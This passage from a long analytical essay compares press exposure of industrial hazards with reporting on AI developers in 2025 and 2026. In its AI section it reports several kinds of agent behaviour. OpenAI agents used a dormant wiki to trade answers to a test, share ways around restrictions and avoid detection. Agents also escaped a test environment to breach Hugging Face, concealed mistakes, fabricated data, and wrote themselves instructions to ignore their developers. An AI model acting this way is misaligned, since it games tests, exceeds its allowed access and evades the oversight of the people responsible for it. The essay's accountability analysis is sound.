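Heese had not expected these results. He told Nieman Reports he had thought social media or non-profit groups might take over a local paper's role as a monitor. The study suggests that they did not fully do so between 2000 and 2017. It provides much weaker evidence about rare and catastrophic hazards, because it mostly counts ordinary violations that inspectors know how to find.

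### Toxic emissions and public shaming

Newspapers that stay open also seem to affect pollution. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* describes a study by Pamela Campa of the Stockholm School of Economics, who looked for local coverage of the 20 largest polluters in each American state and found it for only 4 percent of them. Emissions from plants that made consumer goods fell by 29 percent after a newspaper reported on them, relative to plants without coverage. Before the reporting, emissions from the two groups had followed similar trends.

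In one of Campa's examples, a power plant in Somerset, Massachusetts, released almost a million pounds of toxic substances in 2000. A local paper reported in 2002 that the plant was the state's third-largest emitter, and later that year the plant submitted data showing only 400,000 pounds. Companies normally submit figures for the previous calendar year, so releases may have fallen before the article appeared. That makes the example weak, and the comparison across many plants is better evidence.

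Campa also found that plants eight kilometres from four newspapers emitted 9 percent less than plants eight kilometres from one. To test whether this was because places with many newspapers might have more educated and politically active residents, she repeated the analysis with universities, which cluster in similar places, and found no such effect. The link with newspapers appeared only in industries that sell to consumers, including oil and gas, perhaps because a company that sells chemicals to other companies may have less to fear from local coverage.

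*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined an OSHA rule on publicizing workplace safety penalties. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a fixed amount. This threshold, which OSHA did not announce publicly, was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others (Johnson, 2017, an earlier draft). The rule came close to a natural experiment because a company fined $41,000 had probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but in most regions only the first appeared in a press release. Johnson could therefore compare what happened near companies just above the threshold and just below it.

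After a press release, violations fell by 73 percent at other facilities in the same sector within five kilometres, and serious accidents fell too. Earlier research that Johnson cites found that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected facility by between 28 and 48 percent. In the published paper, he estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match one press release. His draft gave the same 73 percent reduction but put the number of inspections at 40 or more. The number evidently depends on how he converted the reduction into inspections, so the reduction itself is the safer figure to use.

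Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that local news coverage made the press releases more effective, but employers improved only where unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that publicity gives workers leverage only if they can bargain. Florida is a "right-to-work" state, where unions cannot require workers to pay fees, and Johnson used such laws as one sign of weak unions. The Tampa smelter series may therefore have changed Gopher without making other Florida employers more careful.

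OSHA's inspectors had already found the violations described in these press releases, so newspapers only had to report them. Reporting them costs much less than an 18-month investigation and, for common violations, may prevent more injuries, but it cannot help with a hazard that the regulator has not found.

### A miss: the General Motors ignition switch

Fear of exposure also does little when a company misjudges a danger. In the early 2000s, General Motors fitted several small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

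GM's engineers knew about the stalling but treated it as an inconvenience. A few newspaper car writers described it in 2005, without learning that it could also disable the airbags. NHTSA later considered reports of airbags that failed to inflate but decided against a formal investigation.

A lawsuit finally exposed the danger. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a crash in her Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued GM. Their lawyer, Lance Cooper, had an engineer compare her switch with a newer replacement, and the engineer found that GM had strengthened the part without changing its number. Cooper could then question GM's engineers under oath. The company began to recall the cars in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted more than 100 death claims.

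The press missed this hazard for almost nine years after those first articles, though the decisive test required little more than two switches and someone who knew what to look for. Cooper had the wrecked car, a financial reason to hire an engineer, and the power to demand documents. A reporter with only the complaints about stalling had none of these, and no obvious reason to take a switch apart.

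### The industrial cases compared

| Case | Who first held the evidence | What reporters added | When they reported | Lead time | Response | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Pinto | Ford's engineers | Made the crash tests public | 1977, after deaths | 9 to 12 months before six more deaths | Ford agreed to a recall in 9 months | Death toll too high, cost memo misread |
| Bhopal | Workers and company auditors | Predicted a mass release of gas | 1982, before the disaster | 26 months | No inquiry | Said everyone would die |
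| Audi 5000 | Nobody, for the fault described | Broadcast owners' accounts and a staged film | 1986, after accidents | None | Federal study blamed pedal errors | Probably wrong about the cause |
| Firestone tires | Firestone, Ford, an insurer and lawyers | Connected scattered crashes | February 2000, after deaths | Different for each driver | Recall in 6 months | An adviser overestimated the number of cases |
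| GM ignition switch | GM's engineers | Described stalling only | 2005, without the airbag danger | None | Recall in 2014, after a lawsuit | Missed the deadly part |
| Flint lead | A resident, then an EPA expert | Published the expert's memo and helped test taps | July 2015, after 14½ months | None for water already drunk | New water supply in 3 months | No serious error known |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Showed that the safety analysis did not match the plane | March 2019, a week after the second crash | None | Official inquiries | Emphasised the less important hazard rating |
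| Tampa smelter | The company | Compared its records with safety limits | March 2021, after years of exposure | None for lead already absorbed | Inspection in 12 days | Did not compare illness with similar workers |

In every case where the hazard was real, someone, usually the company, had evidence of it before the press did. Reporters mostly verified that evidence, pieced it together or made it public. When they were wrong about a real hazard, they tended to be wrong about its size or cause, which suggests that a regulator should investigate a well-documented report even if its numbers look inflated.

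Only Keswani published a clear warning before the main harm began, and he had the least effect. The other successful reports appeared after people had been hurt but while others were still at risk. The 737 MAX investigation might have belonged to this group if the second crash had happened a year later.

### Six conditions for an early warning

These cases suggest that reporting is most likely to give a useful warning under six conditions:

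1. An insider or a record holds the evidence and can reach a reporter.
2. The hazard leaves traces that outsiders can check.
3. Reporters have enough time and technical skill.
4. They do not depend on the industry's money or favour.
5. The harm is slow or repeated enough for a warning to matter.
6. An authority is able and willing to act.

Flint is an unusually good test of how access to evidence affects reporting, because the same reporters covered the same water system during the same months. They exposed the lead after obtaining Del Toral's memo, but missed the outbreak of Legionnaires' disease because nobody leaked the case numbers in time. Insiders have good reason to stay silent. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82 percent of fraud cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed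 as a result of exposing the fraud.

Others also have to be able to test the evidence. Firestone's critics could point to claims and lawsuits, and NHTSA could examine the tires for hidden cracks. Outsiders could notice almost nothing about MCAS before the first crash, and even afterwards Gates needed a source to show him the certification document. Testable evidence also protects companies from false alarms. In the Audi case, such evidence included the police report, which suggested that the driver's foot had caused the acceleration.

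Time explains why only one of Houston's two attempts at the Firestone story succeeded. KPRC dropped the story when its reporter left, while KHOU's investigative unit kept looking even though its first case led nowhere. Investigating the Tampa smelter also required technical knowledge, which the reporters gained by training as inspectors of lead hazards. Campa suspects that a shortage of environmental specialists is one reason local papers ignored almost all the largest polluters.

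Independence is harder to judge from the outside. The *Seattle Times* investigated Boeing although many of its readers worked there and its aerospace reporter relied on sources at the company. Heese and colleagues cite a contrasting case study, which found the local press reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont over pollution and attributed this to DuPont's influence as an advertiser and financial supporter. Local papers earned roughly 60 percent of their revenue from advertising, and other research cited by Heese and colleagues found that they slanted news in favour of local advertisers. These pressures cannot have silenced local papers altogether, because violations rose when the papers closed.

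Reporters can also depend too heavily on a company's opponents, as *60 Minutes* did in the Audi case. Guyette himself worked for a campaigning group, but others could confirm his evidence.

A warning can prevent an injury only if the investigation and the response are both finished before the injury happens. KHOU needed about ten weeks from its first tip to its broadcast, and Firestone announced the recall six months later, about 36 weeks after the tip. The tires kept failing one at a time, so a recall could still protect many drivers even after this delay. The two MAX crashes were 19 weeks apart. If a reporter had started on the day of the first crash and worked as fast as KHOU, and the regulator had acted as fast as NHTSA, the response would still have come about four months after the second crash.

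In Bhopal, there was plenty of time to act, but no government was willing to. In Tampa, OSHA sent inspectors within two weeks, although it had ignored the plant for years. The statistics suggest that the "authority" need not be a regulator. Johnson found that employers responded to publicity where workers had strong unions, and Campa found that companies that sold to consumers did too. Someone who reads the report must be able to penalize the company for doing nothing.

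These conditions come from the cases above, so those cases cannot also prove them. Bhopal lacked several of them, including outside access to the plant and a willing government, and nobody can tell which would have been enough to prevent the disaster. In the GM case, there were company records, a part that anyone could examine and years of repeated crashes, but the press still missed the defect, so meeting conditions on the list does not guarantee early warning. A fairer test would apply the conditions to an industry outside these cases, such as AI development (see "Whether reporting on AI developers meets the conditions").

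### Why the cases cannot give a detection rate

The table cannot show how often journalists find serious hazards, because most of its cases are ones that a reporter made famous. The GM switch is included only because a lawyer exposed it, and hazards that nobody has found are missing.

The record of false alarms has a similar bias. People remember the *60 Minutes* and *Dateline* errors because famous programmes were accusing famous companies. A mistaken story about a small manufacturer might ruin the company without anyone ever studying the error.

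A detection rate is the number of hazards found divided by the number that exist, and the cases here include only some of the hazards found. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) found a way to estimate the total number of frauds, including undetected ones. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's other clients then came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that investigators found fraud at 9 percent of these former clients but at only 3 percent of similar companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most one fraud in three. It may have caught fewer, because the extra scrutiny would also have missed some.

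The researchers also found that about one in three frauds is detected, although their estimates ranged from 29 to 52 percent depending on how they defined misconduct. In their earlier study, the media had brought 13 percent of the known frauds to light. Multiplying the two results suggests that the press was the first to expose 4 to 7 percent of all frauds at large American companies. This estimate is very rough because the two studies used different samples and definitions, but it is far lower than a list of famous exposés would suggest.

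The same percentage may not apply to cars or chemical plants. To estimate the percentage in those industries, researchers would need a set of hazards found without the help of publicity, for example through inspections of randomly chosen factories. They could then check how many had already appeared in the press. Safety recalls would be easier to start with, but a list of recalls leaves out defects that nobody has noticed.

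## What reporters have exposed about AI developers, 2025 and 2026

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Anthropic and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like carmakers, they can sell products that harm their users. They also build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can break into someone else's computers while its developer is still training or testing it, so a product may endanger people before it goes on sale.

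In 2025 and 2026, reporters exposed several incidents of both kinds. The most revealing one took place on an almost forgotten German website.

### Fifteen thousand edits on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board, and they made more than 15,000 edits in roughly two months. SiliconANGLE instead gives about 17,000 posts, and Senator Blumenthal (2026) gives nearly 20,000 in a letter to OpenAI.

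According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, a commentary in Mowshowitz's AI newsletter (2026), OpenAI had given these agents harmless web-search tasks. The agents used the wiki to trade answers to a timed test. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions and discussed how to avoid detection. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, they made backup pages and told one another where to find them. They may also have tried to impersonate the site's administrators.

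Experts disagreed with OpenAI about how serious this was. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed, according to Outlook Business. Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, read some of the messages and compared them to the workings of an underground network. The direct harm seems to have been small, mostly cleanup work for one moderator. The incident matters more as a near miss, like the earlier equipment trouble that could have warned the nuclear industry before Three Mile Island. Agents with a harmless task had worked together to cheat and hide it without being told to.

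Two outside researchers found the edits in late August while searching the open web for signs of agents behaving in unauthorised ways. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, points out that they had no tip and no access to OpenAI's systems. With two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

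Their evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong:

- The edits came at superhuman speed and concerned the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests.
- About half the agents used names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly.

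Anyone can choose a username, and Azure has many customers. The employees' visits were harder to explain away.

In the industrial cases, reporters usually needed an insider or a company file to learn of the hazard. Here the evidence had been on a public website, DseWiki, since May, but nobody had a reason to look there. The site's moderator evidently noticed the pages in June but may have taken them for ordinary spam.

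### What Reuters added

The researchers gave their report to Reuters, which published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on September 4, 2026. The researchers could show what the agents had done, but only people inside OpenAI could say how the company had handled it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. At the time, executives were dealing with the fallout from a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

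Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at activity of this kind, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." In the Fortune article *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, Nolan (2026) reports the stronger claim that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet.

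This dispute remains unresolved. Having four sources makes the account more credible than having one, but all are anonymous, and people who lost an internal argument may describe it unfairly. OpenAI's denial covers only the lawyers and does not rule out resistance from others at the company.

OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show it the report before publication, which it said prevented a meaningful response. The complaint is fair, since Gopher had the Tampa reporters' findings for five weeks. However, OpenAI answered specific questions about its lawyers and its link with Hugging Face, so Reuters must have put at least some of its claims to the company. OpenAI also confirmed the central finding the day after publication.

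The spokesperson said the German activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. The first claim is probably right, since Fortune (2026) reports that researchers believe a separate group of agents was responsible. The second is less convincing, because OpenAI's August technical report on the breach had a chapter on relevant earlier activity. That chapter described how agents had sent one another messages in May through Artifactory, an internal file repository. Agents doing much the same thing on a public website that month would have fitted well there.

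### When OpenAI learned of it

On September 5, OpenAI posted a statement on the social network X that acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". It said that its practices for disclosing misalignment, the industry's term for AI behaviour that its developers did not intend, needed to expand. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki, pledges more transparency* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately answer when asked what it had known or why it had waited. The date therefore has to come from other evidence:

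| Evidence | OpenAI knew by | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff visited the wiki at about the time the activity stopped | June | A visit does not show who understood the problem |
| Two people told Reuters that officials had learned of it "weeks ago" | August | Vague and anonymous |
| OpenAI's reply to a congressman mentioned activities in May and June | August 31 | May refer to other incidents |
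| The European Commission had received an incident report | September 7 | The Commission would not say when it arrived |

The visits are the best evidence for the earliest date, though accounts differ on their timing. Reuters places them after the episode, while Mowshowitz writes that they came right before all the activity stopped. If he is right, OpenAI may have stopped the agents itself. Blumenthal writes that the researchers similarly suggested the company knew by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access.

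The congressman, Texas Democrat Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or tests. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complains that a footnote in the company's reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but did not describe or count them. The footnote might refer only to the messages in Artifactory. Even so, OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to tell Congress about the wiki two days before Casar wrote, and did not take it.

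The accounts of June and August can both be true. An engineer may have seen the wiki in June and ended the agents' access without realising how much they had written, and senior officials may have learned of it only while investigating the Hugging Face breach. If so, some people at OpenAI had known about the wiki for at least nine weeks when Reuters published, and its leaders had known for several weeks. The evidence is good enough to conclude that OpenAI knew well before the public did, but not that its leaders knew in June.

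OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, so a public description of the wiki in late June would have given about two weeks' warning. Mowshowitz treats the timing as one of the most serious parts of the case, since OpenAI would have known that its agents were working together when it decided how to run later tests. But an announcement in June would probably not have stopped the attack. The agents on the wiki had permission to use the web, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI also already had a more specific warning than the wiki could have given it. According to Casar, its own security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, and the company let its tests continue each time.

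European law may have required OpenAI to report the incident to officials. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the company has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not fit either category well. These reports go to the authorities, not the public. If OpenAI reported the incident to the Commission before September 4, a regulator knew about the wiki while American lawmakers and the site's users did not.

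### More sites

After the story, as after KHOU's broadcast about Firestone tires, people knew what to look for. Volunteers soon found other places where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). By September 9, Fortune was reporting 12 more websites. Reuters counted at least ten in a follow-up story and described a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal sites of two Polish technology workers, and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software. None of their owners replied to Reuters. Slade Byrd told Fortune that the agents had been active before and after the period covered in the original report.

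The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and announced its findings on October 5. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found edits it believed came from OpenAI's agents, almost all in test areas that ordinary readers do not see. A few were potentially malicious attempts to misuse a citation tool. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, some of which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of Wikimedia's data services in May.

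Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or used them to coordinate. The outage is still the clearest sign of practical harm from this group of incidents, though heavy traffic from other sources could also have played a part. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's chief product and technology officer, objected that AI companies were leaving others, including small organisations, to detect agents. The owner of a chemistry wiki from 2008 probably lacked the staff that Wikimedia had to investigate.

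### Six incidents and a set of deadlines

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new procedure for reporting such behaviour. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, the earliest had happened the previous October, about 11 months before. The incidents were:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into summaries of its own work that told it to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
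- During training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looked for other people's leaked credentials and then fabricated company earnings when it could not find the real figures.
- Models put files on public hosting services, in October and January, without asking the user.
- Agents exchanged answers through Artifactory although OpenAI meant to keep their training runs separate.
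- Agents that were working together uploaded a workbook to public sites, despite instructions to use only local files.

Under the new procedure, any OpenAI employee can flag a case for review. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if the case is ready to disclose, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which will generally involve third parties, take longer. Security and legal obligations can also delay the details. Staff who think the company should disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

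DseWiki belonged to a third party, so OpenAI would probably have put it on the slow track, and neither short deadline would have applied. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it does not have to. The procedure therefore allows the longest delays in the cases outsiders most need to know about.

But it may have had some effect. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email. No reporter appears to have forced the disclosure. It came within a few weeks of the incident, far quicker than 11 months, though this case was easy to publish because nothing had left the company.

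OpenAI released the framework 12 days after Reuters' story, having promised it the day after the story appeared. The press doesn't deserve all the credit, since the Hugging Face breach had already put the company under pressure. But OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without announcing anything similar. The company set the deadlines itself and can change them. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the step was voluntary because there was no industry-wide standard.

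### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's chatbots allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said these passages were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry, and a large group of state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about child safety.

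As with the Pinto, the main evidence was the company's own document, and Meta confirmed it, so readers did not have to trust an unnamed source. The document showed what Meta permitted, but not how often its chatbots had such conversations or how many children they harmed. Still, reviewers at the company had approved the rules, so the problem went beyond one chatbot's mistake.

Before the story appeared, Reuters' questions also led Meta to delete the paragraph granting the permission. Meta could do this at once, whereas Boeing needed new software and months of work to correct the 737 MAX fault that Gates had asked about. Changing how a chatbot behaves takes longer than deleting a paragraph, and the deletion does not prove that the behaviour stopped.

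### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an attacker carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Later that month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the Canadian police, but OpenAI banned the account without doing so.

OpenAI replied that the conversations had not shown a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, which was its standard for a referral, and that it had contacted the police after the attack. Canada's minister for AI summoned OpenAI's representatives for an explanation, and the company said it would change how it decided when to alert the police.

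OpenAI's decision not to alert the police may have been reasonable given what it knew in June. Very few people who describe violence to a chatbot go on to commit it, so even a careful reviewer would raise many false alarms, as reporters do when they suspect products. A wrong referral could send armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel. The employees' concern is evidence that the decision was not reasonable, but the murder that followed makes their argument look stronger than it may have seemed then.

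The *Journal*'s report could not help the victims, but it revealed that a private company was making such decisions under a rule Canadians had no say in. That rule still applied to other users, so the report could affect the next case.

### Gemini in three companies' systems

In September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Google disclosed the intrusions only when asked. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to similar breaches, so Google would not have been the first to come forward.

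The case shows that a reporter can prompt a disclosure by asking a question, even when the reporter cannot inspect the system. But the reporter must already suspect something or think to ask. Until then, outsiders cannot tell a developer that has had no incidents from one that has kept quiet about them.

Google's admission also makes it harder to blame such intrusions on one careless company, since models from three developers have now entered other organisations' systems. The intrusions may have had different causes, however. The breaches by Anthropic's models followed a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw.

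### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

The *New York Times* in September 2026 and Reuters in November reported that OpenAI had ignored security warnings from its staff. Blumenthal cites a Time magazine report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time before the Hugging Face breach. Senator Hawley said it was reckless of OpenAI to keep testing after detecting problematic behaviour. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, the evidence for that charge comes from OpenAI's own account that an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board.

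OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism, telling Fried and Sabin that it had lacked sufficient security controls to catch these incidents and that its models had advanced faster than it predicted. Neither point settles whether managers ignored a particular warning. Staff at any large company raise many concerns, and after an accident the correct ones are easy to pick out. At Boeing, Ewbank's proposal for better sensor checks looked far more important after two crashes than it had in 2014.

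A stronger test is whether a warning was specific and whether anyone answered it. The security alerts of June 27 and July 5 were specific, because they concerned suspicious activity in the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI published its staff's warnings with dates and replies, outsiders could judge whether anyone answered them. For now, outsiders depend on employees who speak to reporters, often at some risk to their jobs (see "Whether reporting on AI developers meets the conditions").

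### When the victim or the developer spoke first

The companies involved, not reporters, broke the most serious story of 2026. Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, three days after the attack ended. It had the evidence on its own servers and no reason to protect the attacker. The attacker was a group of OpenAI's agents, but Hugging Face did not know that yet. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, according to the Hindustan Times, and named itself as the source on July 21.

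*OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (Nairametrics, 2026) reports that the breach was wider than OpenAI had first described and reached a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company. Outside investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated on an improvised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

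OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to carry out that investigation. They had access that no reporter could expect, but OpenAI limited it. Casar complains that the researchers had six days of supervised access and could examine only June 26 to July 13. Blumenthal, citing the *New York Times*, says OpenAI provided data on a single week. In either case, they could not examine the message boards from May. Redwood Research explains that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Redwood's account, apart from a description of the investigation's scope and terms. If OpenAI removed something important that the researchers could not even describe, the account had to include a note at the top saying so. This requirement guards against misleading cuts, but it cannot reveal an incident that was outside the investigation from the start.

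The authorities responded to the Hugging Face breach at least as strongly as they did to any newspaper exposé. State Attorneys General (2026) told OpenAI on August 4 to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal law. On August 10, 29 members of Congress asked OpenAI for its logs, and Hawley later sent 16 questions. Lawmakers evidently needed someone to make an incident public before they would act on it, but they did not need a journalist to discover it.

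Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30. Three versions of its Claude model had broken into three organisations during security tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Twenty-two members of Congress wrote to the company, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this without being pressed by a reporter. But it did so nine days after OpenAI had identified itself, when every developer could expect to be asked about similar incidents, and some of the tests dated from April.

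The Australian government was the first to tell the public that an OpenAI agent had reached a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent allegedly gained access to non-public data in June, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*, a Macedonian news article. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether the agent had affected other government systems. Like Hugging Face, a government that has suffered an intrusion can examine its own records without the developer's permission.

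### Who made each incident public

| Incident | Who found it | Who published first | How long the developer had known | When the report came | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters, from Meta's document | Reuters, August 2025 | Since it approved the rules | After Meta began removing them | Senate inquiry |
| Tumbler Ridge account | OpenAI | *Wall Street Journal*, February 2026 | 8 months | After the attack | OpenAI promised to change its rule on alerting police |
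| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Had alerts from June 27, but had not yet linked its agents to the breach | 3 days after the attack | Investigations by Congress and states |
| Claude test breaches | Anthropic | Anthropic, July 2026 | Unclear | Up to 4 months after a breach | Letter from 22 members of Congress |
| DseWiki | Two outside researchers, though OpenAI already knew | Reuters and the researchers, September 2026 | Weeks, probably since June | 2 to 3 months after the activity | OpenAI confirmed it in 1 day and set deadlines in 12 |
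| OpenAI's six incidents | OpenAI | OpenAI, September 2026 | Unclear | Up to 11 months after an incident | New reporting procedure |
| Gemini intrusions | Unclear | *Wall Street Journal*, September 2026 | Unclear | After the intrusions | Google confirmed them when asked |
| OpenAI staff warnings | OpenAI staff | *New York Times* and Reuters, September and November 2026 | Since staff raised them | After the Hugging Face breach | Congress was already questioning OpenAI |
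| Medicare portal | Unclear | Australian government, 2026 | Unclear | After access in June | Forensic investigation |
| Wikimedia edits and traffic | Wikimedia | Wikimedia, October 2026 | Unclear | About 5 months after the outage | Wikimedia asked developers to make agents identifiable |

News organisations were the first to expose half of these ten cases. As with the industrial cases, this doesn't show what share of all incidents they expose first, because many incidents may still be secret. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives some idea of how many there could be. Many of those incidents may be trivial or duplicates, but even if only one in a thousand is serious, there would be dozens of serious incidents.

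The delays were typical of the industry. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, compiled 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosure took 14 to 18 weeks for DseWiki, depending on when in May the agents began, and less than a week for Hugging Face, which could see the damage itself. Only 24 percent of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and only 12 percent gave the exact model and version. Manifold has a commercial interest in alarming customers, but its figures are more likely to understate the delay than to exaggerate it, because they leave out incidents that are still secret.

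### Danger and silence

Reuters' report on Meta is the clearest case of journalists exposing a danger that was still present. Children were using the chatbots, and Meta's rules permitted the conduct until Reuters asked about it. The reports on OpenAI's staff warnings also concerned a danger, weak security, but the Hugging Face breach had already made it obvious. These reports revealed that people inside the company had noticed it earlier.

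The *Journal*'s report on Gemini mainly revealed that Google had not announced the intrusions, which had already happened. The Tumbler Ridge report likewise revealed that OpenAI had decided not to tell the police about a user who later killed people.

DseWiki belongs to both groups. The researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had cooperated to evade control on sites whose owners didn't know what was happening, and Reuters reported that the company had kept silent about it. The danger was still current in September, because OpenAI had not explained why its agents behaved this way and volunteers kept finding more sites.

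A report that a company kept quiet about an incident can prevent further harm, even after the original harm is over, if it leads others to check their own systems. Wikimedia had evidence of the agents' activity in its records for months, including traffic that may have helped cause an outage, but it connected this activity with OpenAI only after learning what to look for from the reports on other sites.

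## Whether reporting on AI developers meets the conditions

By late 2026, reporting on AI developers met one of the six conditions for early warning, partly met four and failed the last. A few large newsrooms had enough time and skill to investigate. Their access to evidence and their independence varied by case, as did whether a warning could still help. When they exposed a danger, no American regulator had clear power to make the developer remove it.

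### Insiders and records: partly met

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher with nearly $2 million at stake, refused to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). After the press covered the story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their equity, and released most of them from the promise.

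That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported their argument that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they also asked companies not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that they gave few details of the dangers, which the signatories blamed on their confidentiality agreements. OpenAI no longer banned staff from criticizing the company, but they still had to keep its secrets.

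The company could also dismiss people it suspected of sharing those secrets. On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new OpenAI model would reveal less of its "thinking". Within weeks, OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with the suspected leaker, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI fired all three researchers on October 1, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

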